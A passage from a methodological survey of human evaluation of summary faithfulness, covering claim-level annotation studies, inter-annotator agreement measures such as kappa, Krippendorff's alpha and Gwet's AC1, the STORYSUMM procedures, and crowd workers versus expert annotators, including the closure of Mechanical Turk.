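Pagnoni and colleagues counted meaningless sentences as factual errors, but for FEQA, Durmus and colleagues had annotators judge faithfulness only for sentences that at least four of five people had found meaningful. This helps systems that write many meaningless sentences. On XSum, annotators found 66 per cent of the PGC system's sentences meaningful, against 90 per cent of BERTSUM's. PGC's faithfulness score of 40 per cent therefore covers only its meaningful sentences.

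Annotators still disagreed about faithfulness when they used the tree. On XSum, 70 to 72 per cent of them gave the majority answer for a typical sentence. Random answers would have produced about 69 per cent if five people judged each sentence at this step, as they did at the first.

### Claims about whole books

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) recruited 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, because having annotators read a novel just to check five summaries of it would cost far too much. Five language models each summarised 26 books. The books were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them in training. GPT-4 then split the models' summaries into 3,158 claims.

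One reader judged all five summaries of a book and labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partially supported or impossible to verify, giving reasons and, where possible, quotations. This took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, or $40 per summary. Each book had roughly 120 claims, so each claim took more than five minutes, compared with about 40 seconds per clause in the LongEval highlighting test.

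| Model | Faithful | Partially supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

All five models are now obsolete, but the figures show how much the scoring rule matters. Every claim was faithful in only five summaries, so the strict rule would give almost every summary a zero. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored nearly the same on faithful claims, but GPT-4 made far fewer outright errors, so its lead depends on how much credit partly supported claims deserve.

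Kim and colleagues classified 205 unfaithful claims. The largest groups concerned the state of a character or relationship (39 per cent) and events (32 per cent). According to one claim, a character's father presses him to join the family business, but in the book the father pays bribes to get him his dream job. Refuting about half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning from the book, while 37 per cent contradicted something stated directly in it.

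### Precision and recall in health conclusions

Annotators can use claims to measure relevance as well as consistency if they check them in both directions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems' answers to medical questions with Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence from many studies. Factual precision depends on how many facts in the answer the review supports. Factual recall is the share of facts in the review authors' conclusions that the answer covers, much like a score based on atomic content units.

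Two doctors agreed less on precision (kappa = 0.52, on 129 facts) than on recall (0.66, on 119 facts). With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, the difference between the tasks may explain it. For precision, the doctors had to search a long review and choose between "supported", "not supported" and "contradicted". For recall, they only had to look for a fact in one paragraph and answer yes or no. Each judgement took about six minutes, so an answer with 30 facts would take each doctor about three hours. The researchers used a language model to judge the full set.

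Their precision formula also penalises contradictions twice:

precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted).

F would score 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) because "April" contradicts the source. If its one error had been an added county instead, it would score 0.80. The strict rule would have been little use in this study because nearly every answer from every system contained at least one fact the review did not support.

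### Errors that lie between claims

Splitting a summary into smaller units can break a false statement into true parts. In one of the stories that Subbiah and colleagues used, a man turns a woman down and his husband calls her "Karen". The summary has her "turned down by a gay man who calls her a Karen". A gay man did turn her down and a gay man did call her Karen, but they were different men. Annotators who judged the summary sentence by sentence missed the error, and it would be even harder to notice if they checked each claim separately.

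The order of events can also be lost when a summary is split into single claims. Readers in FABLES, who commented on each summary as a whole as well, mentioned problems with chronology in 33 to 62 per cent of summaries, depending on the model. They mentioned important omissions, which labels on single claims cannot record, in 52 to 85 per cent.

Researchers can ask about the connection separately. Zhou and colleagues asked whether claims about financial reports matched each figure with the right interpretation, and their three annotators gave identical ratings on this question more often than on any other. Researchers can also keep the context within the claim, as Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to do with time, place and cause, but then the whole claim counts as wrong if one detail is wrong.

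*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) proposes a compromise that splits each claim into a core and separate qualifiers. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the population is the core, and the year and the exclusion are two further units. A wrong year then makes one of the three units wrong. On 157 machine-written biographies, the resulting scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, but two older splitting methods usually came within about 0.02 of that. The structure seems to matter more for locating errors than for ranking texts.

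### Mistakes in the splitting

A badly extracted claim can make a good summary look wrong. If software turns F's first sentence into "The council voted in April", annotators will reject a claim that isn't in F. Leaving several claims together can instead hide an error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes an automatic checker that tended to accept such combined claims when the evidence supported only part of them.

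The checks published so far are mostly reassuring. Kim and colleagues traced all 100 claims in a sample back to the summaries, although with a sample that small the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. In the health study, two doctors examined 469 extracted facts and found 96 per cent faithful to the original sentence. About one sentence in ten produced redundant facts, which would make the same content count more than once in the score. An error rate of 4 per cent is a serious problem when the best systems are 95 per cent accurate, though it matters little when systems get half their facts wrong.

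### Trivial and grave errors

A count that weights every claim equally gives F the same score for a wrong month as it would for reporting that the council had voted to keep the pool open. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention the Pyramid method's weights as one alternative. With the weights from the earlier Harwick example, the wrong month would reduce F's score to 8/11, or 73 per cent. But a false vote count would not lower the score at all, because none of the imagined references mentioned the vote count. Weights based on relevance can therefore give little or no penalty for errors in details that few writers would include.

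Severity labels address the problem more directly by recording what harm an error could do. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) had six clinicians check 29 machine-written summaries of hospital stays by patients with HIV. The researchers found that single medical terms were too small a unit and sentences too large, so they highlighted conditions, treatments and actions by hand, about 27 per summary.

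The clinicians checked whether each highlighted element appeared in the patient's notes. If it did, they marked it as correct, as having incorrect details, or as missing details whose absence could mislead. They then rated each incorrect or missing detail as critical if it could harm the patient's present or future treatment, and as minor otherwise.

| Label | Share of all elements | Share of these errors that were critical |
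|---|---|---|
| Incorrect details | 11% | 57% |
| Missing details | 3% | 37% |
| Not in the notes | 4% | Not asked |

In Adams and colleagues' study of clinical summaries, the average summary had nearly five errors, about two of them critical. Wording alone does not show whether an error is critical. One summary copied "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, but by the time of discharge the patient was gravely ill and the advice was wrong. The difference between minor and critical errors was often subtle, and clinicians' reasons for their ratings were usually specific to the patient. Severity labels therefore need annotators who understand how someone will use the summary. This is harder for news, where annotators have no equivalent of a treatment plan for judging which errors are critical.

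## Agreement between annotators, and why it does not prove them right

*Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) takes three senses of reliability from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. Stability means the same person gives the same answer later. Reproducibility means different people, working separately, give the same answer. Accuracy means the answer matches a known correct one. Coefficients of agreement between annotators, such as Krippendorff's alpha, measure only reproducibility.

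### From percentage agreement to Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It does not correct for agreement by chance, so two people who labelled every sentence consistent without reading any would score 100 per cent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. If both annotators call half the sentences inconsistent, Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. Kappa is negative if the annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

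Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each sentence, it takes the share of annotator pairs who agree. With three annotators, this share is 1 if they are unanimous and 1/3 if they split two to one. Every sentence needs the same number of answers, but the answers can come from different people, which suits crowdsourcing.

Both kappas treat a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but it works only for two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha has neither limitation:

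alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two answers about the same summary. The expected disagreement is the average distance between any two answers in the data, whichever summaries they are about. Researchers choose the distance to suit the scale, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose two annotators rate the factual consistency of four of the Harwick summaries:

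| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Second annotator | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

If every mismatch counts as 1, the observed disagreement is 0.5, the expected disagreement is 0.79 and alpha is 0.36. If each mismatch counts as the squared difference between the ratings, the observed disagreement is still 0.5, but the expected disagreement is 5 and alpha is 0.90. The second alpha is fairer for a rating scale, since the annotators never differ by more than a point.

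The table draws mainly on *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing between these measures. The table also includes Gwet's AC1, covered in the next example.

| Measure | Annotators | Yes-or-no labels | Ordered scores | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Pairs | Yes, without correction for chance | Ignores near misses | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Yes | Weighted version | No |
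| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | Yes | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | Related measure, AC2 | Yes |

Amidei and colleagues surveyed 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 in which people evaluated machine-written text. Only 24 reported agreement between annotators, and nine of those used a coefficient that did not suit their data.

### When errors are rare

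Suppose two annotators judge 100 sentences. They both call 90 consistent and 2 inconsistent, and they split over the other 8, with each rejecting 4 that the other accepts. They agree on 92 per cent of the sentences. Each has used "consistent" 94 times and "inconsistent" 6 times, so

Pe = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, and

kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

Suppose instead that errors are common, and the annotators both accept 46 sentences, both reject 46 and split over 8 as before. Agreement is still 92 per cent, but Pe falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.84. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It also affects Krippendorff's alpha, which is about 0.29 in the first case as well. The problem grows for studies of factual consistency as systems improve and make fewer errors.

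The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for such data. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that use one of them. In the first case, the estimate is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.11, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.91. The documentation of the evaluation package *ragR* (2026) explains that the estimate shrinks as one label becomes dominant, so AC1 stays close to the percentage agreement.

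The argument for AC1 is that kappa attributes too much agreement to chance. Kappa counts 89 agreements as chance because that is how many we would expect if the annotators assigned labels blindly at their usual rates. But if these two read the sentences, they probably agreed on most of the 90 because those sentences were consistent.

The objection is that AC1 flatters annotators who rarely find errors, as the last two rows of this table show.

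| Case | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare | 90 | 2 | 8 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Errors are common | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One rejects 6, the other none | 94 | 0 | 6 | 94% | 0 | 0.94 |
| Each rejects about 6 at random | About 88 | Fewer than 1 | About 11 | 89% | 0 | 0.87 |

If one annotator stops looking for errors, AC1 rises from 0.91 to 0.94. Two annotators who reject sentences at random score 0.87, slightly below the pair in the first row. A high AC1 therefore shows that annotators mostly gave the same label, but it doesn't show that they can find the same errors.

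A more direct check is to calculate agreement on the rejected sentences alone. In the first case, the annotators made 12 rejections between them, and 4 of these (two each) were of sentences that both rejected, so agreement is 33 per cent. This figure is close to kappa here and easier to interpret, but two shared rejections are very little evidence. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.29 runs from just below zero to about 0.65, whereas the interval for the kappa of 0.84 runs from about 0.73 to 0.95. James recommends reporting such intervals with every coefficient.

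### Papers that report several coefficients

Some recent papers, including some outside summarisation, report several measures of agreement. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two people marked whether each of ten themes, several of them rare, was present in 1,482 online posts about an AI model. The table compares their average agreement with that of Jung and colleagues' doctors, who checked facts in health conclusions, and Zhou and colleagues' annotators, who rated claims about financial reports.

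| Paper and question | Exact agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*: themes in posts | 95% | About 0.51 | About 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Jung and colleagues: precision | 69% | 0.52 | – | 0.55 |
| Jung and colleagues: recall | 83% | 0.66 | – | 0.67 |
| Zhou and colleagues: support for numbers | 70% | – | 0.60 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues: support for analysis | 72% | – | 0.48 | – |
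| Zhou and colleagues: link between the two | 75% | – | 0.53 | – |

The pairs of annotators in the first two rows seem equally reliable by kappa, which is almost the same for both, but the first pair seems far more reliable by AC1. The paper on online posts uses AC1 as its main measure, but also reports agreement on the posts in which a theme was present, which guards against the objection to AC1.

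In Zhou and colleagues' study, the question with the lowest exact agreement has the highest alpha. The study counts exact agreement only when all three annotators gave the same rating, so even a one-point difference counts as disagreement. Alpha accounts for the size of the differences and how much the ratings varied overall.

Kappa can also fail when an annotator gives every item the same label. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary on harms from AI, kappa was 0.000 for some sets of items because one annotator had done this. If both annotators use the same single label for every item, Pe is 1 and the formula divides by zero. For that reason, *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares labels from two language models, reports only percentage agreement and AC1 for one group of papers.

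Jung and colleagues used AC1 alone to measure agreement when checking the quality of the questions and facts that language models had prepared for their study. For the facts, AC1 between the two doctors ranged from 0.60 to 0.96 across four criteria. More than 90 per cent of the items passed on every criterion, so these figures don't show whether the doctors agreed about which ones were faulty.

### Stable system scores from annotators who disagree

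Researchers who only want to rank systems may not need annotators to agree about each summary, but they do need system averages that would stay much the same if they repeated the study. Split-half reliability estimates how stable these averages are by dividing the judgements into two halves and correlating the systems' averages from each. Researchers usually repeat this with many random splits and report the mean correlation.

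Suppose the summaries of three systems deserve ratings of 4, 3.5 and 3, and individual ratings vary randomly around those values with a standard deviation of one point. Two annotators who rate the same summary will often differ, and alpha will be only about 0.14. But with 300 ratings per system, each half contains 150, so the errors mostly cancel out in each half's average and split-half reliability will be about 0.96. Steen and Markert's coherence ratings follow the same pattern, with an alpha of 0.22 and a split-half reliability of 0.96.

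Averaging also helps with single summaries, though less. If r is the reliability of one annotator's ratings, the reliability of the average of k annotators is roughly

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With an r of 0.22 and three annotators, the reliability of the averaged score is 0.46. James describes a related measure, k-rater reliability, for studies that publish averaged labels. It measures something different from alpha, and both are useful to anyone reusing individual scores, for example to test an automatic metric.

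Split-half reliability depends on how researchers divide the judgements. If three people rated everything, a random division puts some of each person's judgements in both halves, so one person's dislike of a system lowers its average in both. Keeping all of each annotator's judgements in the same half is a stricter test. Neither method can reveal a bias that all the annotators share, such as a preference for longer summaries.

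### The dispute over low agreement

Researchers often judge coefficients against fixed thresholds. Krippendorff (1980) rejects data with a coefficient below 0.67 and treats data between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative. Landis and Koch, whose scale is also popular, call agreement moderate from 0.41 to 0.60 and almost perfect above 0.80. FRANK's kappa of 0.58 for whether a sentence was wrong is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale but too low to use on Krippendorff's. Amidei and colleagues call the choice of scale arbitrary and note that most evaluations in their survey would fail Krippendorff's test. The average coefficient was 0.62 in papers that used alpha and 0.53 in papers that used Fleiss' kappa.

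One response to low agreement is to improve the study. *RankME* notes that earlier research tended to blame inconsistent ratings on users' preferences, but shows that a better response format makes the ratings more consistent. Godwin and Piwek expected ordinary English speakers to agree about whether machine-written questions were relevant and fluent, but they did not. Godwin and Piwek then had three annotators discuss the criteria and repeat the task three times, after which agreement on one criterion reached 0.94.

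Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, reject the assumption that higher agreement is always desirable or possible. They tried to write guidelines for judging machine-written questions. Two of them and two volunteers tested each version on a new set of questions. After three rounds of revision, the annotators still disagreed in ways that no change to the guidelines had removed. The paper attributes this to differences in how people use and interpret language, and warns that forcing annotators to agree could lead developers to build systems that write less like people. It also objects to Godwin and Piwek's method, because one group can reach an agreement through discussion that another group would not share.

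Part of their case comes from an earlier study of English grammar annotation by Geoffrey Sampson and Anna Babarczy. Two experts who followed a 449-page scheme still disagreed, mainly because the scheme was hard to apply rather than because it was vague. This supports the claim that better guidelines can't remove all disagreement, but it fits less well with the claim that the remaining disagreement is valuable, because an expert who misapplies a clear rule has made a mistake.

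Amidei and colleagues (2019) propose reporting correlation alongside agreement, because a strict judge and a lenient one can disagree about every score and still rank the texts alike. Suppose one annotator rates summaries A to D as 5, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 3, 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but alpha is −0.04. Correlation is more relevant for comparing systems, provided that both annotators rate every system. The two-point gap matters if the study has to establish how many summaries are acceptable.

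Annotators who give different answers can both be right. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for disagreement that results from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and separates it from disagreement that carries information. Someone who accepts summary B, in which campaigners vote to close the pool, has made a mistake, but two people who disagree about the "because" in summary E may both have read carefully. When rating relevance, a taxpayer and a swimmer can want different facts from the same article, and the average of their ratings then matches neither reader's view.

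Researchers can partly distinguish differences of opinion from noise by asking the same annotators the same question again. Annotators who repeat their own answers but differ from each other probably hold different views, but if they contradict themselves, much of the disagreement is noise. In Tang and colleagues' study of factual consistency, workers' second ratings differed from their first by nearly a point on average, which suggests noise. Few studies of summaries include this check.

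### STORYSUMM: three procedures, three sets of errors

Low agreement at least warns researchers that something may be wrong. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah and colleagues tested whether high agreement can be trusted. They collected 32 amateur short stories from the discussion site Reddit and had three language models summarise each one, making 96 summaries. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139. Three procedures then produced separate labels:

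- Annotators: Three fluent English speakers, hired through the freelance platform Upwork after a pilot exercise, judged each sentence as faithful or unfaithful and explained every rejection. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- Experts: Three of the authors labelled whole summaries, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a shared verdict. This took about ten hours.
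- Annotators with suggestions: GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies in each summary. Three new Upwork workers read the list, said whether they accepted each point and why, and labelled the whole summary.

The first group had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, which is almost perfect on Landis and Koch's scale, and passed 63.5 per cent of the summaries. Most studies would have stopped at this result. Before their discussion, the experts were unanimous on only 46 per cent of the summaries, while three people guessing would have been unanimous on about 25 per cent.

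The researchers then merged the labels. They accepted every rejection by the first group and the experts, but checked the third group's by hand, because GPT-4 had sometimes led annotators to mark errors that weren't there. In one story, a character called Hope suffers under a curse that literally fell on her father. GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling her a victim of the curse, and the annotators wrongly agreed. On the merged labels, 60 summaries were unfaithful, and the faithful share fell from 63.5 to 37.5 per cent.

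| | Annotators | Experts | Annotators with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.85 | 0.27 before discussion | 0.23 |
| Summaries rejected | 35 | 43 | 65 |
| Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | 35 | 43 | 50 |
| Found by no other procedure | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Faithful summaries rejected, of 36 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The procedure with the highest agreement missed the most unfaithful summaries, 25 of the 60. The kappas are not strictly comparable, since the first group judged sentences and the others judged whole summaries. The last row has two zeros because those groups' rejections were accepted without a further check. Each procedure found real errors that the other two had missed. Only the first group noticed that a summary kept changing the narrator's gender. Only the experts objected that a stray dog was not really called Tomorrow, a name he had taken from a girl's "I'll see you tomorrow".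 Only the third group noticed that a summary had a rescue team about to leave when the story did not.

There are probably more than 60 unfaithful summaries. Experts found 24 of the 35 summaries that the first group had rejected, or 69 per cent. If they found the same share of all unfaithful summaries, the 43 they found imply a total of about 63. The true total may be higher, because this estimate assumes that the two groups missed errors independently, but people tend to notice obvious errors and overlook subtle ones.

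### Majority votes as truth

The first group could miss many errors and still have a high kappa because annotators who all overlook the same problem will agree that a sentence is fine. In one story, the narrator says of a woman, "Her heart was mine", and later cuts it out. The summary describes a narrator who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, and the annotators accepted it. The error is obvious once someone points it out, but a vote can't reveal an error that every annotator missed.

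A vote can even discard errors that somebody did notice. Suppose that each of three annotators has the same chance of noticing an error, independently of the others:

| Chance that one annotator notices | At least two of three notice | At least one of three notices |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 30% | 22% | 66% |

A majority vote is better than a single annotator at catching obvious errors but worse at catching errors that most people overlook, and adding more annotators widens the gap. Rejecting a sentence whenever any annotator rejects it would catch more of the overlooked errors, but it would also reject more good sentences. If three annotators each wrongly reject 5 per cent of the good sentences, independently of one another, a majority rejects fewer than 1 per cent of them, while at least one annotator rejects 14 per cent.

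Subbiah and colleagues therefore recommend using several procedures and groups of annotators, and asking annotators to locate and explain each error so that someone can check and merge the rejections. Any study could also take a step that requires less work, which is to review the sentences that only one annotator rejected before the vote overrides that rejection. *STORYSUMM* is small, and fiction is easier to misread than news. But Cattan and colleagues' workers also found errors in XSum news summaries that earlier annotators had passed.

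Treating the vote as truth also penalises more careful judges. Subbiah and colleagues tested an automatic checker in which GPT-4 judged each claim in a summary. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Against the first group's majority labels, the checker scored 67 per cent and the experts 69, but the experts' 19 additional finds counted as mistakes under those labels. Against the merged labels, the checker scored 65 per cent and the experts 86. The second comparison favours the experts, because the merged labels include all their own rejections, but the first would have led a reader to conclude that the checker could replace them.

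## Crowd workers, experts and the platforms that supply them

Different groups of annotators can judge the same summaries very differently. Researchers usually choose between crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, and experts, who may be professional assessors, summarisation researchers or specialists such as the clinicians in Adams and colleagues' study. Most of the evidence comparing the two comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

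### How Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small online tasks. A requester, such as a research group, posted a batch of tasks, set a fixed price for each and set conditions for who could take them. Workers picked tasks and submitted answers, and the requester approved or rejected each answer and paid only for approved work. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), requesters had 30 days to decide, after which the platform approved the work automatically.

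Most studies first filtered workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's tasks that requesters had approved. It was a poor measure of accuracy, because careless work counted as approved if nobody checked it and a single unfair requester could ruin a good record. For a worker with 1,000 approvals and no rejections, a batch of 50 rejections would cut the rate to 95 per cent, too low for any of the studies described below. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists mass rejections of finished work among the problems workers faced. She once relied on the platform for full-time work and later became an organiser with Turkopticon, a group that workers ran to help each other.

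### The closure and the alternatives

Wheatley (2026) reported in early July, in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*, that the marketplace would soon stop taking new customers. An earlier version of Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* gives the date as 30 July. Existing customers could continue until 30 September, when Amazon closed the service permanently. In a notice on the Mechanical Turk home page, Amazon gave no reason beyond a regular assessment of its services. The platform once had more than 500,000 workers but had been losing ground to newer competitors, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026).

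Researchers can now recruit annotators in several ways:

- Online panels: Prolific is one of the rivals that TechSpot names. Another is Connect, run by CloudResearch, a company that used to help researchers find good Mechanical Turk workers. According to CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026), its Mechanical Turk service stopped on the day the marketplace closed.
- Freelance sites: Subbiah and colleagues hired their annotators through Upwork.
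- Specialist firms: Scale AI and Mercor recruit people to help train AI models.
- In-house annotators: Cao and colleagues did their own labelling with the help of students.

Since Mechanical Turk closed, researchers can no longer filter workers by their approval rates there or repeat an old study with the same pool of workers. Changing platform can also require new ethics paperwork. Lee (2026), in *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*, told researchers at the University of Nebraska to review their approved protocols and submit a change request where the closure affected them. Former requesters can consult their transaction history until 28 January 2027.

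### Non-experts against official assessors

*Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010) tested whether Mechanical Turk workers would rank summarisation systems in the same order as experts had. It used data from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, a shared evaluation in which each system produced a 100-word summary of ten news documents for each of 44 topics. Eight official assessors had scored the summaries from 1 to 10, with one assessor per summary. Gillick and Liu chose eight systems and had two workers score each of their summaries on the same scale. The table shows the average scores for overall quality.

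| System | Official assessors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 7.03 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 |
| D | 4.20 | 6.15 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 |
| F | 3.64 | 7.06 |
| G | 3.57 | 5.82 |
| H | 3.20 | 5.75 |

System F copied the opening of the most recent document. The assessors and the workers both gave it the highest score for linguistic quality, but the assessors ranked it sixth overall, while the workers ranked it first. Gillick and Liu conclude that workers had trouble separating content from readability.

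The workers ranked the other seven systems almost exactly as the assessors did, with only D and E changing places. The correlation between the two columns is 0.66 with F and 0.98 without it. The crowd's most serious error was to overrate F, whose summaries read well but left out important content. Gillick and Liu had chosen systems that covered the whole range of quality, so the high correlation doesn't mean that workers could separate systems of similar quality.

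The workers also had a different task, because Gillick and Liu saved time by showing them two reference summaries instead of the ten documents. Workers were warned that scores too far from other people's would be rejected. A worker who believed this had a reason to guess the popular answer, and F's readable summaries were a safe choice for a high score.

Individual scores were noisy. Two workers who scored the same summary for overall quality differed by 2.4 points on average. Gillick and Liu attributed 44 per cent of the variation in workers' scores to differences between judges, against 28 per cent for assessors. That comparison exaggerates the difference. Each worker completed only about five tasks, so there were well over a hundred workers, enough that random scores alone could produce a figure of around 30 per cent.

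The assessors were not very consistent either. In 226 cases, two systems submitted identical summaries and the same assessor scored both. The two scores for overall quality matched in only 53 per cent of these cases, though they were within one point in 93 per cent.

### SummEval's crowd and experts

In SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts rate the same summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, written by 16 systems (the results table has 17 rows, two of them for versions of PEGASUS). Both crowd workers and experts had the same instructions and could see the source article. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The summaries appeared in random order in groups of five, and each group included the reference summary as a common point of comparison.

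The crowd workers came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97 per cent. Their pay averaged $12 an hour. Two of the three experts had published conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

The experts then reviewed their disagreements in a second round, but the workers did not.

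| Group | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.49 |
| Experts, first round | 0.41 |
| Experts, second round | 0.71 |

Judging independently, the crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did. But when Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's ratings for every summary, the two groups' averages were almost uncorrelated.

Random error cannot easily explain such a low figure. With an alpha of 0.49, the average of five workers' ratings should have a reliability of about 0.83, and with an alpha of 0.71, the average of three experts' ratings should have a reliability of about 0.88. If both groups had been judging the same qualities, the correlation between their averages should have been around 0.85. These estimates are rough because Fabbri and colleagues report a single alpha for all four properties, but they suggest that the two groups had consistently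 different ideas of what they were rating.

The printed examples give some idea of the difference. An accurate, well-written summary of the Buckingham Palace guard's fall got 5.0 from the experts on all four properties and between 3.4 and 3.8 from the workers. Another summary, which wrongly said that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", got 2.0 for consistency from the experts and 3.4 from the workers. A reference summary that ended by inviting readers to click for more Manchester United news got 2.3 for relevance from the experts and 4.4 from the workers.

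### Quality or conformity in the second round

The experts' alpha may have risen from 0.41 to 0.71 because they corrected their mistakes or because they gave in to each other, and the procedure allowed both. When any two experts' scores differed by more than two points, all three experts checked their scores again, unless two of them were within a point of each other, in which case only the third did. Experts could see each other's earlier scores while they rechecked.

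Suppose two experts fail to notice that summary B ("Campaigners voted 7 to 4 to close the pool") names the wrong voters and rate its consistency at 5, while the third notices the error and gives it a 1. Under this rule, only the third expert has to reconsider. If that expert defers to the others and raises the score to 5, agreement becomes perfect, but the ratings no longer record the error. If the third expert had instead misread an accurate summary, the same change would make the ratings more accurate, and alpha would rise by the same amount.

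Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could pull scores towards the average, and they encouraged the experts to stay critical. The experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence after the second round, so they had not simply copied each other. Their scores in the printed examples also match faults that any reader can check, though Fabbri and colleagues chose those examples. A better test would give the changed items to new experts who had not seen any scores.

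Until someone does this, 0.71 is best read as the level of agreement among experts who had compared their judgements. The experts' first-round figure of 0.41 is the fair comparison with the workers' 0.49. Neither figure shows which group was more accurate.

### One task on two platforms

Subbiah and colleagues chose Upwork for *STORYSUMM* after testing it against Mechanical Turk. Four annotators from each platform labelled all 96 story summaries as faithful or unfaithful, and a summary passed if at least three of the four judged it faithful. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97 per cent of the summaries and the Upwork workers 64 per cent. Subbiah and colleagues report passing 45 per cent themselves.

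That last figure may be a mistake. When the authors later agreed on the expert labels, they rejected 43 summaries (45 per cent) and passed the other 55 per cent. The order of the three groups is the same either way.

The Mechanical Turk workers therefore rejected only about three summaries. Under the study's final labels, which combined the findings of three procedures, 60 were unfaithful, so these workers missed at least 57. The result looks more like most of them accepting nearly everything, which is also the quickest way to finish. They were not clicking at random, since four people guessing would have passed only 31 per cent of the summaries.

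Subbiah and colleagues advise against using Mechanical Turk to judge faithfulness, and cite 2023 research that found a dramatic decline in the quality of its responses over the previous decade. Their own test involved only eight workers and one kind of text, and it doesn't show whether the difference came from the platform, the pay or the particular people. Still, the Mechanical Turk labels would have made a system that often misreports its sources look almost flawless.

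### What screening catches

Researchers use several checks to exclude unsuitable annotators, and each has a blind spot.

| Check | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Workers whose tasks requesters often rejected | Poor work that nobody reviewed |
| Qualification test | People who misunderstand the question | People who take care only during the test |
| Attention check, such as an instruction to choose a certain answer | People who don't read the text | Attentive people with poor judgement |
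| Planted statements with known answers | People who guess or always give the same answer | People who miss errors subtler than the planted ones |
| Minimum time | People who rush | People who leave the page open and then guess |
| Written reasons | Rejections without a good basis | Errors that the annotator never noticed |

A high approval rate does not guarantee that a crowd worker will pay attention. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) admitted only workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent, yet 62 of the 200 who took part failed an attention check.

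Some of the planted statements should be false, because a worker who calls everything consistent would get every true one right. For the Harwick item, researchers could mix "The pool opened in 1968" with "The pool opened in 1986". With four true and four false statements, a worker who guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right. As a related check, Gillick and Liu recommend having workers score some summaries that experts have already scored.

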